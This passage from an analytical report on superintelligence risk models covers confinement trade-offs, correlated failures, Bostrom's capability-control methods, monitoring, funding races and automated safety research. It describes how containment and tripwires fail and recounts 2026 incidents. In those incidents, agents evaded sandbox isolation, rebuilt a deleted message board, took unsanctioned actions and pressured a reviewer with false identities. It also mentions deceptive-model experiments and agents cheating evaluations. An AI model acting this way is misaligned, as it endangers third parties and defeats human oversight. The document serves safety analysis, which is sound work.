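These rules assume that a measure changes only one factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model interactions between their layers of defence. Baum and colleagues examine such an interaction for confinement, which could mean disconnecting an AI from the internet and placing it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

Strong confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but could also make it harder to give the AI safe goals. AI systems learn to recognise faces from many images, often with guidance from human trainers. An AI might similarly learn human values by observing how people make decisions and reason about ethics. Isolation could deprive it of this material and of contact with trainers. Barrett and Baum also note that confinement does not necessarily increase safety.

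Bostrom has proposed a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. Goertzel criticised this plan and argued for an open project. In his view, an AI that engages with human minds and other AIs while it modifies itself is less likely to develop in an undesired direction.

The combined figures make it possible to calculate how much harm to the learning of values would cancel the benefit of confinement. Suppose, as an illustration, that confinement lowers the probability that containment fails from 0.51 to 0.31. If nothing else changed, the total risk would fall from 25 to 15 percent. Let *h* be the probability that humans fail to make the goals safe once confinement is in place. The risk is back where it started when

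0.31 × *h* = 0.51 × 0.55, so *h* = 0.2805 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.90

The probability that the AI fails to correct its own goals appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Confinement therefore helps unless it raises the probability that humans fail from 0.55 to more than about 0.90.

If confinement has a weaker effect on containment, a much smaller increase in human failure can cancel its benefit. If it lowered the probability that containment fails only to 0.46, an increase in the probability of human failure from 0.55 to 0.61 would be enough. If it cut the probability that containment fails by more than 45 percent, to below 0.28, it would lower the risk even if it made human attempts at safe goals certain to fail, because a probability cannot rise above 1.

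The more likely humans are to make the AI's goals safe without confinement, the more confinement must reduce containment failures to guarantee a benefit. On Bostrom's figures, that chance is only 10 percent, so confinement can do little further harm, and any cut of more than 10 percent in containment failures lowers the total probability of catastrophe. On Goertzel's figures, the chance is 60 percent and confinement could eliminate it, so only a cut of more than 60 percent is sure to help. Each man's view of confinement fits his other beliefs.

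Confinement could also affect the AI's ability to correct its own goals. Baum and colleagues believe that an agent's values come mainly from its cognitive architecture and its interaction with its environment, and confinement restricts that interaction. If confinement made self-correction impossible, the break-even point in the main example would fall from about 0.90 to 0.82.

Baum and colleagues suggest that developers could ease the trade-off by placing a large dataset of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement, so that the AI could learn from people without contacting them. They do not estimate how either failure probability changes with the strength of confinement. Choosing the best strength would require both estimates, and the break-even calculation only shows how to compare two strengths.

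### Other routes and other projects

All these calculations concern one project and one route to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes several routes, including an AI that pursues the wrong goals on its own, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. It warns that blocking an essential step in one route lowers the risk from that route, but that nobody should draw conclusions about the overall risk without also examining the other routes. The paper also covers the collapse of civilisation through systems less capable than superintelligence, but the warning applies here too.

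Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent from a self-improving seed AI and, independently, 10 percent from a superintelligence that humans build directly. Humanity avoids both with probability 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, so the total risk is 32.5 percent. Halving the risk from seed AI lowers the total to about 21 percent, a cut of about a third. An intervention that acts on only one route can't reduce the total below the risk from the other, so even a perfect intervention against seed AI leaves a 10 percent risk. If developers respond to a ban on seed AI by trying to build superintelligence directly, that minimum will rise.

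The same arithmetic applies to projects. Baum and colleagues leave the effect of several superintelligent systems to future research, but note that avoiding catastrophe from all of them may be important. If three independent projects each have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that none does is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42, so the total risk is about 58 percent.

If a safety measure halves the risk in every project that adopts it, the total falls to 43 percent when two projects adopt it (1 − 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.75) and to 33 percent when all three do. The first adoption lowers the total by 7 points, the second by 8 and the third by almost 10. Later adoptions lower the total more because fewer dangerous projects remain that could cause the catastrophe anyway. Within a single project, however, each additional safeguard removes fewer points than it would have alone.

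The number of projects that adopt a safeguard can matter as much as how well it works. If one project becomes completely safe and the other two don't change, the total risk is 44 percent, slightly higher than if two projects each halved their risk. A laboratory that develops an excellent safeguard may therefore reduce the total risk more by helping its rivals adopt a mediocre version than by perfecting its own.

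This calculation assumes that every project gets the chance to cause a catastrophe. If the first superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage shuts out its rivals, the risk depends only on the winner's safety. With three equally likely winners, the risk is 25 percent, and it falls to 17 percent if two of them adopt the measure. But the measure might slow its adopters down. If that raised the third project's chance of winning from one in three to two in three, the risk would fall only to 21 percent, about half as much.

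### Shared causes of failure

Multiplying the separate probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more or less likely. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but if the same conditions defeat every safeguard, it is 0.1, the same as with one safeguard.

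To see how much the weaknesses of real safeguards overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or an early tendency to deceive. Three of the techniques were training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger system. By their analysis, five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. They call the analysis exploratory and uncertain, and it rests on theoretical argument rather than tests of how often the techniques fail together. But the three techniques use much the same training process, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

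The same doubt applies to the 2017 figures. They put the probability that containment fails at 0.51, that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe at 0.55, and that the AI fails to correct itself at 0.905. With these figures, the chance that all three happen could be anything from 0 to 51 percent. It is 51 percent if the other two failures occur whenever containment fails, and 0 if one safeguard always works whenever the other two fail. The 25 percent figure depends on the three estimates and on the assumption that the failures are independent.

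A deceptive AI is an obvious shared cause. Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that the AI is a skilled deceiver, in which case containment and human attempts at safe goals each fail with probability 0.9. If it is not a deceiver, they fail with probabilities of about 0.34 and 0.40. Averaged over the two cases, these figures give the same 0.51 and 0.55 as before. But the probability that both fail is now

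0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.34 × 0.40 ≈ 0.34

Under independence it was 0.28. If the probability that the AI fails to correct itself stays at 0.905, the total risk is 31 percent instead of 25 percent.

The shared cause also changes how much interventions reduce the risk. Suppose better confinement halves the probability that an AI escapes, but only for AIs that are not deceivers. The overall probability that containment fails drops from 0.51 to 0.39, a cut of 24 percent. The total risk falls by only 14 percent, from 31 to 26 percent, rather than by the 24 percent expected from the rule for products, because the AIs that the new confinement stops are the ones most likely to have had safe goals already. Research that made the AI half as likely to be a deceiver would lower the total risk to 22 percent, because it would make both failures less likely.

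Analysts can still multiply the probabilities if they ask experts how likely humans are to fail to make the goals safe in cases where containment has already failed, rather than how likely this failure is overall. In the example this probability is about 0.665, and 0.51 × 0.665 × 0.905 gives the correct 31 percent. An intervention can change this number too. The better confinement raises it to 0.75, because deceivers make up a larger share of the AIs that still escape.

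Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that simple risk models often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Bayesian networks avoid this problem, but large ones are hard to compute, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for them. Fully describing how six yes-or-no conditions depend on one another takes 63 probabilities, compared with six if the conditions are independent.

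Laboratories use similar training methods, so a shared cause can make several projects fail together, as well as several safeguards. The table uses the same three projects, each with a 25 percent risk, and compares full independence with the opposite extreme, in which a single cause makes the riskier projects fail whenever a safer one does.

| Projects in which a measure halves the risk | Total risk if projects are independent | Total risk if they share one cause |
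|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 25% |
| One | 51% | 25% |
| Two | 43% | 25% |
| Three | 33% | 12.5% |

With a shared cause, the total starts lower because the three failures coincide. But halving the risk in only one or two projects doesn't reduce the total, because the remaining project still fails in every case where the others would have failed. The total falls only once all three projects adopt the measure.

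## What can limits on what a system is able to do achieve?

Baum and colleagues put the probability that containment fails at roughly one half. Most proposals for lowering that probability limit what an AI system is able to do, whatever its goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this approach capability control and contrasted it with motivation selection, which means giving the system goals that serve people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* between an AI's motivations and the options open to it, and he treats both as things to control.

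Developers would have to apply either kind of control before a system becomes superintelligent. Afterwards, it might have a decisive strategic advantage that would prevent people from imposing limits on it.

### Bostrom's methods

The simplest method is confinement, or "boxing". A commentary on Bostrom's chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes two forms. Physical confinement keeps the machine in a sealed place with only a few chosen ways to act on the world. Informational confinement restricts what data goes in and out. At the extreme, people type in questions and the AI can answer only yes or no. Both forms make escape less likely, but they stop helping once the AI manipulates its operators or finds a channel that nobody closed, such as radio waves from its processor.

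Restricting a system to answering questions, which makes it an oracle, is a milder form of confinement. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, find considerable challenges even in this narrow design. An oracle still affects the world through the people who follow its advice, so the restriction protects them only while they can check the answers. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. That would expose a false answer only if at least one oracle lacked the fault that produced it.

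Stunting means handicapping the AI with slow hardware, little memory or limited data. It acts earlier in the fault tree than confinement, on the takeoff itself, because a handicapped system has fewer resources for improving itself. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because a system stunted too little can overcome its handicap, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software. Restricting the data is also unreliable, since an AI that sees only facts about one branch of chemistry might infer a great deal about the rest of the world. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*, reading-group notes on his book, one participant proposed never showing the AI any program code. Another replied that analysing structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the AI might work out programming for itself.

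Bostrom also considered rewards. Designers could build an AI whose final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, which people would store securely and destroy if the AI tried to seize them. The first of these tokens would provide 99 percent of all the value the AI could ever obtain, the second 99 percent of what remained, and so on. Suppose that defecting carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1 percent. If everything the AI can still gain counts as 1, the next token is worth 0.99 and all later ones together are worth 0.01. The AI can then expect:

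- at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802 if it defects, even if defecting secures every later token;
- more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 if it cooperates, before counting any later tokens.

The AI therefore does better to cooperate if cooperation offers even a 1 percent chance of the later tokens. This method targets deterrence, which none of ASI-PATH's five interventions does. It stops working if the AI doubts that people will keep giving it tokens. An AI that feared a change of regime or a human error might take precautions that endanger people. Bostrom also doubted that people could tell whether the AI's work was beneficial.

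Tripwires shut a project down when the AI crosses a set boundary. Bostrom distinguished three types, each of which addresses a different part of the fault tree. Behavioural tripwires guard against escape by detecting attempts to break out. Ability tripwires guard against a takeoff by responding to new skills or unusually fast improvement. Content tripwires guard against unsafe goals by monitoring the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final values. Developers can add bait that tempts a badly motivated AI to reveal itself. A tripwire stops helping when the AI learns to avoid it, or when developers grow tired of interruptions and ignore it.

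### The forms in use today

Laboratories and outside testers now use descendants of these methods.

| Measure | Event that it makes less likely | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted network access | Escape from containment | The system finds an open route, or its operators need it online |
| Monitoring | Escape, or a takeoff that nobody notices | The system hides its actions or acts faster than people respond |
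| Filters that block dangerous requests | Harmful use by customers, which ASI-PATH does not model | Inside the laboratory, where staff can switch the filters off |
| Restricted or staged release | Outsiders using the system to build a seed AI | Inside the laboratory and among its trusted partners |

Filters withhold a dangerous ability from users without removing it from the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can switch off developers' filters to measure what a model can do without them. Removing the ability would be a form of stunting, and Bostrom's dilemma would apply.

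In a staged release, a laboratory first uses a model internally, then gives it to trusted partners, and only later offers it to the public. Each stage gives people time to find faults while relatively few have access. Anthropic has restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5 model, according to the iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI acted at an even earlier stage in August 2026, when it restricted its own work with Astra. Only internal limits like these address the self-improvement route, because a model can speed up its developer's research long before any customer sees it.

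The value of monitoring depends on how much people check and how quickly. In an invented example, reviewers check 1 percent of an AI's actions at random. If the AI needs 20 harmful actions to escape, the chance that they miss all of them is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If it needs 300, the chance is 5 percent. But even reviewers who check every action can't prevent the escape if the AI finishes before they look.

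### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main cause was an internal-only research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

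About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from a short investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for which three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents ran in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). They communicated through infrastructure that the sandboxes shared, so the sandboxes were not independent safeguards.

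The behaviour first emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At one point OpenAI deleted the agents' message board, rebuilt the system that hosted it and revoked their credentials, but the agents created another board by a different method and resumed collaborating, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

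AISI found a different failure in its own tests later that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
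| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. No agent broke out of the sandbox. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff then ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour.

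Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and that some of the newly reported attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded. Anthropic had already disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta later disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company.

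Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were wrongly treating these failures as the same. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, the common failure was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI's case complicates that view, because a monitor raised an alarm on 27 June and people chose to carry on. Better detectors would not have stopped them, but an automatic shutdown might have, as might a rule that only someone outside the project may overrule an alarm.

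### From these incidents to a superintelligence

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of AISI's runs, but this is not an estimate of how often containment fails, because AISI had not tried to cut the agents off from the internet. It also chose conditions that made such actions more likely: the task was to hack, the filters were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe that no solution existed within the rules. Some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

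The runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence of safety, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would still get through nine independent runs without incident 39 percent of the time.

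The disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not include the number of comparable tests that passed without incident, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The known cases may also be only a fraction of the total. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

Even an accurate rate would describe agents that people could still switch off and that came nowhere near decisive strategic advantage. A measure that fails against today's models will almost certainly fail against a much more capable system unless somebody improves it. Success against today's models is weaker evidence that a measure will keep working, because a stronger system could find strategies that neither the models nor the testers had thought of.

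Experts disagree about what the behaviour means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute sees it as the old problem of systems reaching their goals by shortcuts their designers did not intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour may be hard to eliminate because it appears in systems from several developers, all of which have strong financial reasons to prevent it. More careful test design should remove much of the problem if Mitchell is right, but if Hobbhahn is right, similar incidents will continue even in well-designed tests and developers will have to rely more on containment.

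Goertzel argued that a deceptive AI would give itself away early, and in these incidents agents did give themselves away at both OpenAI and AISI. But exposure helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI had more than a week between the alert and the attack. Baum and colleagues largely sided with Goertzel on containment, but the 2026 record suggests that they should also have asked how often people who notice the danger will stop.

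### Do the limits hold for long enough?

The main argument against capability control is that a much more capable system will find a gap in its restrictions or persuade its keepers to lift them. Designers can close only the gaps they think of, and the system may think of more. Bostrom accepts this argument, saying in remarks published in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) that people could not expect to keep a superintelligence locked up "forever, or even for a short time".

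Some critics consider this too pessimistic. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected simple ways to turn an AI off, such as shutting down the power station that supplies it. It also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who called control an engineering problem and noted that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. Kelly's observation has not held since July 2026. Clegg's point still holds for a system that runs in one known place and whose operators recognise the danger, but a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere before the power was cut, or behave well until it had done so.

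A better reply is that the limits will eventually fail, but they only need to hold while people test weaker systems and work on making the goals of stronger ones safe. Bostrom also said in 2015 that limits could be useful in the initial stages of development. On this view, limits resemble a slowdown because they give people time but solve nothing by themselves.

How much time containment gives researchers depends on the hazard, which is the chance that containment fails in a given month if it has held until then. If the hazard stayed at 1 percent, for example, the chance of failure would be 11 percent over one year and 21 percent over two. If it started at 1 percent but doubled every six months as the system became more capable, the chance of failure would be 17 percent over one year and 60 percent over two. Finishing the safety work in one year instead of two would lower the chance that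 containment fails before the work is done by 10 percentage points in the first case and 43 in the second. The faster capabilities grow, the more the value of containment depends on what researchers achieve early.

Laboratories could also limit the danger by holding the confined system at a fixed level of ability while they study it. An ability tripwire is meant to enforce that limit. This would give safety researchers more time, but only if laboratories were willing to stop improving their products.

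### What confinement costs a developer

A confined system is worth less to its owner because it cannot look things up, use tools freely or act for customers, so sponsors may refuse the restrictions. Even AISI, which has no products to sell, left internet access on during tests because restricting it would have made them less realistic. It now requires a justification for each such decision and is building finer network controls that would let an agent reach little beyond what its task requires.

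Competition makes the slowdown from confinement harder to accept. *Superintelligence 13* points out that a confined AI could fall behind an unconfined one as soon as somebody else is less careful. A careful laboratory can therefore sustain confinement only while it is ahead. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by six months and confinement slows its research by a quarter. The rival gains a quarter of a month every month, so it catches up after 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 months. If confinement halves the speed of research, the rival catches up after 12 months.

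Confinement is therefore useful only until the system can escape or a rival overtakes it, whichever comes first. If the rival would come first, a stronger box that slows research further would be a mistake, and a cheaper box would give more time even if it were no harder to escape from. A rule that bound every developer would remove this pressure, but confined systems would still be less useful. Strong confinement can also make it harder to teach an AI human values, so it has a safety drawback as well as a financial cost.

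Limits may reduce a system's usefulness less than critics fear. *Superintelligence 13* suggests that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owner's goals, if people learned to work with it, or that it could at least help them reach a more stable situation. For example, a laboratory could have a confined system look for flaws in safety methods, since this task needs little contact with the outside world and people can often check the results.

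## What does more funding for safety research buy?

Limits on a system's abilities give researchers time, and funding for safety research helps them use it. The funding is meant to raise the chance that a working safety method exists before the system that needs it. Barrett and Baum write that it may fail to do so because researchers disagree on the best approach and some methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence itself.

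### The chance of finishing first

Let S be the year in which a working safety method is ready, and A the year in which somebody completes the first superintelligence. The method is in time if S < A. Nobody knows either year, so an analyst has to give each possible year a probability. If the two dates are independent, the chance that safety finishes first is

P(S < A) = the sum, over every year t, of P(A = t) × P(S < t)

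The analyst multiplies the probability that superintelligence arrives in a given year by the chance that the method is ready before that year, then adds up the results for all years.

Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2031 to 2040, and the method is equally likely to be ready in any year from 2033 to 2042. If superintelligence arrives in 2034, the chance that the method was ready in an earlier year is 10 percent. If it arrives in 2040, the chance is 70 percent. The average over all ten possible arrival years is 28 percent. More funding makes the whole range of dates for the method earlier.

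| Years by which funding brings the method forward | Chance that the method is ready in time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 72% |

Each year gained adds 8 to 10 percentage points to the chance that the method arrives before superintelligence, because the two are expected at about the same time. If the method were expected between 2040 and 2049, getting it a year earlier would raise that chance only from 0 to 1 percent. More funding for safety research therefore helps least when people expect superintelligence long before the method, which is also when the danger is greatest.

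To turn these figures into a reduction in risk, the analyst also needs to estimate how likely the developers of the first superintelligence are to use the method, and how much using it would lower the probability of catastrophe. If they are 50 percent likely to use it and it would lower the probability by 40 percentage points, a gain of one year lowers the risk by 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

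### What limits the return

Doubling a budget rarely doubles the speed of research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which the pace of capability research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) rises with the square root of compute. If safety research responds to money in the same way, a method that would take ten years to develop at today's annual budget would take about seven at twice the budget and five at four times. The second doubling would save about two years, compared with almost three for the first, and would add twice as much to the annual budget.

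Money also cannot quickly produce experienced researchers. Many junior people want to join the field, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few of them well. An organisation that grows too fast does worse work, so a large grant may sit unspent or pay for weaker projects.

Some work cannot be done until stronger systems exist. Suppose the last two years of work on a method require a model that will exist only one year before superintelligence. Researchers could not then finish the method in time, however much earlier funding they received. The dates S and A are also not independent in this case, because if A is earlier, researchers get the model sooner but have no more time to study it. The formula above would overstate the chance of success.

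Researchers don't agree on the best approach, which is a reason to fund more than one. In the example, if a second project with the same range of dates took a different approach, the chance that at least one method is ready would rise from 28 to 42 percent. That is more than the first project would gain from one extra year, and almost as much as it would gain from two. The advantage is smaller if both approaches could fail for the same reason, which Dung and Mai found to be true of several current training techniques.

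Finally, laboratories may not use what researchers discover, especially if a safety method, like strong confinement, makes their products less useful.

### Current spending and staff

Laboratories publish little about how they divide their resources. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track how laboratories allocate compute, and it released a sample of its own figures. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

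Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If safety's 6 percent share in the July week was typical and applies to the whole sum, safety received about $360 million of compute in those six months, and everything else received about sixteen times as much. The true figure could differ considerably, because the estimate includes internal uses other than research and leaves out salaries. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research and described the returns as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that safety competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

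By one estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. About 500 more worked on non-technical questions such as policy, up from about 100. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, several times as many people as the whole safety field had a year earlier. However, some safety researchers work at Anthropic, and many of its other employees do no research.

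Gan recounts that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that, but it is a share of compute, which is only part of a budget.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

The best-known commitment of resources to safety research failed. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control superintelligence, and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to this amount. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The company dissolved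 the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute later grew tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

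A firmer commitment would have to specify the total, the schedule and who checks compliance. Checking would still be difficult. Gan notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. A laboratory could therefore meet a target of one third by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

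### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate, partly because the same result can serve both. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which laboratories used to turn language models into more useful products. Critics fear that safety work at leading laboratories brings dangerous systems closer.

We can use the race model to weigh this objection. Suppose a grant brings the safety method forward by two years but also brings superintelligence forward by one. In the earlier example, the chance that the method is ready in time rises from 28 to 36 percent instead of 45. If the grant moves both dates by the same amount, the chance doesn't change. Bringing superintelligence forward by a year would also reduce the chance for an unrelated safety project with the same original dates from 28 to 21 percent,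 and governments would have a year less to prepare.

Anthropic argues that some of this effect is worth accepting because safety research requires advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described in 2023. In a meeting that Vox attended, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger planned to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and test whether standard training would remove the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan thought that it might, in which case developers would already have a solution without knowing it. To find out, they needed a model capable of deceiving people.

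This reasoning supports access to advanced models more clearly than it supports building them. If rivals would have built equally capable models at the same time, a safety-minded laboratory adds research without making superintelligence arrive sooner. But if rivals speed up in response to its models, the harm could exceed the benefit. Outsiders cannot observe what would have happened without Anthropic, which is one reason the dispute persists.

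Commercial value also has an advantage for safety, because laboratories are more likely to adopt a method that improves their products. In the earlier example, a grant brings a method forward by two years. If the method has no commercial value, it has a 45 percent chance of being ready in time and, say, a 50 percent chance of being used by the leading developer, so it protects people in 22.5 percent of cases. If it improves products, it might bring superintelligence forward by a year, which cuts its chance of being ready in time to 36 percent, but have an 80 percent chance of adoption. It would then protect people in 29 percent of cases. The commercial method does better despite the lost year, before counting the harm to other projects. With a 60 percent chance of adoption, it would do slightly worse, at 21.6 percent.

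### Automated safety research

AI agents could ease the shortage of trained people. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

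*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the idea more broadly, on ten known faults in language models, including deception, agreement with users' false beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for a training method that would reduce it. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. The agent then used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the model to a separate evaluator.

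The evaluator ran three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on the third therefore scored zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving the score on only the easiest test. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, since laboratories would be unlikely to adopt them.

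For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on another test the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Behaviour improved in almost every case in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents found a better method for all seven faults that these people worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason to divide the labour, with people choosing the tests and refining what the agents find. Cost also supports this division, since an agent's computing cost about $4 an hour,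 excluding the chips for training, compared with $150 for a researcher. At these rates, five agents could run for 48 hours for $960, less than the cost of one person's eight-hour day.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on simulated conversations covering the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. If a model can do most of this work on its successor, safety research might keep pace with a takeoff for longer than if humans did it.

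The agents reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In two runs on agreement with false beliefs, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's models.

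A more basic limit is that all ten faults already had tests. By contrast, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the research needed to align advanced AI consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results people struggle to check. Automated researchers could sabotage such work or fail to find a solution. Even without bad intent, they could produce convincing results with systematic errors that nobody notices. Developers would then release an unsafe system believing they had solved the problem.

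In the race model, such errors make the method look finished before it is. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a method appears ready in time, but a quarter of the methods that appear ready have a hidden fault. The chance of having a working method in time is then 45 percent. In the 15 percent of cases where a faulty method appears ready, the extra research may have increased the danger, because developers might have waited if they had known they had no working method.

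Automation may also help capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues expect the hardest safety failures to appear only during work that lasts days, so each safety experiment will take longer and give less feedback, while capability researchers can get feedback more easily. This makes new tests for dangerous behaviour a higher priority for funders. Agents can already generate methods easily, but they have nothing to optimise until somebody finds a way to measure the behaviour.

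### Cost-effectiveness models

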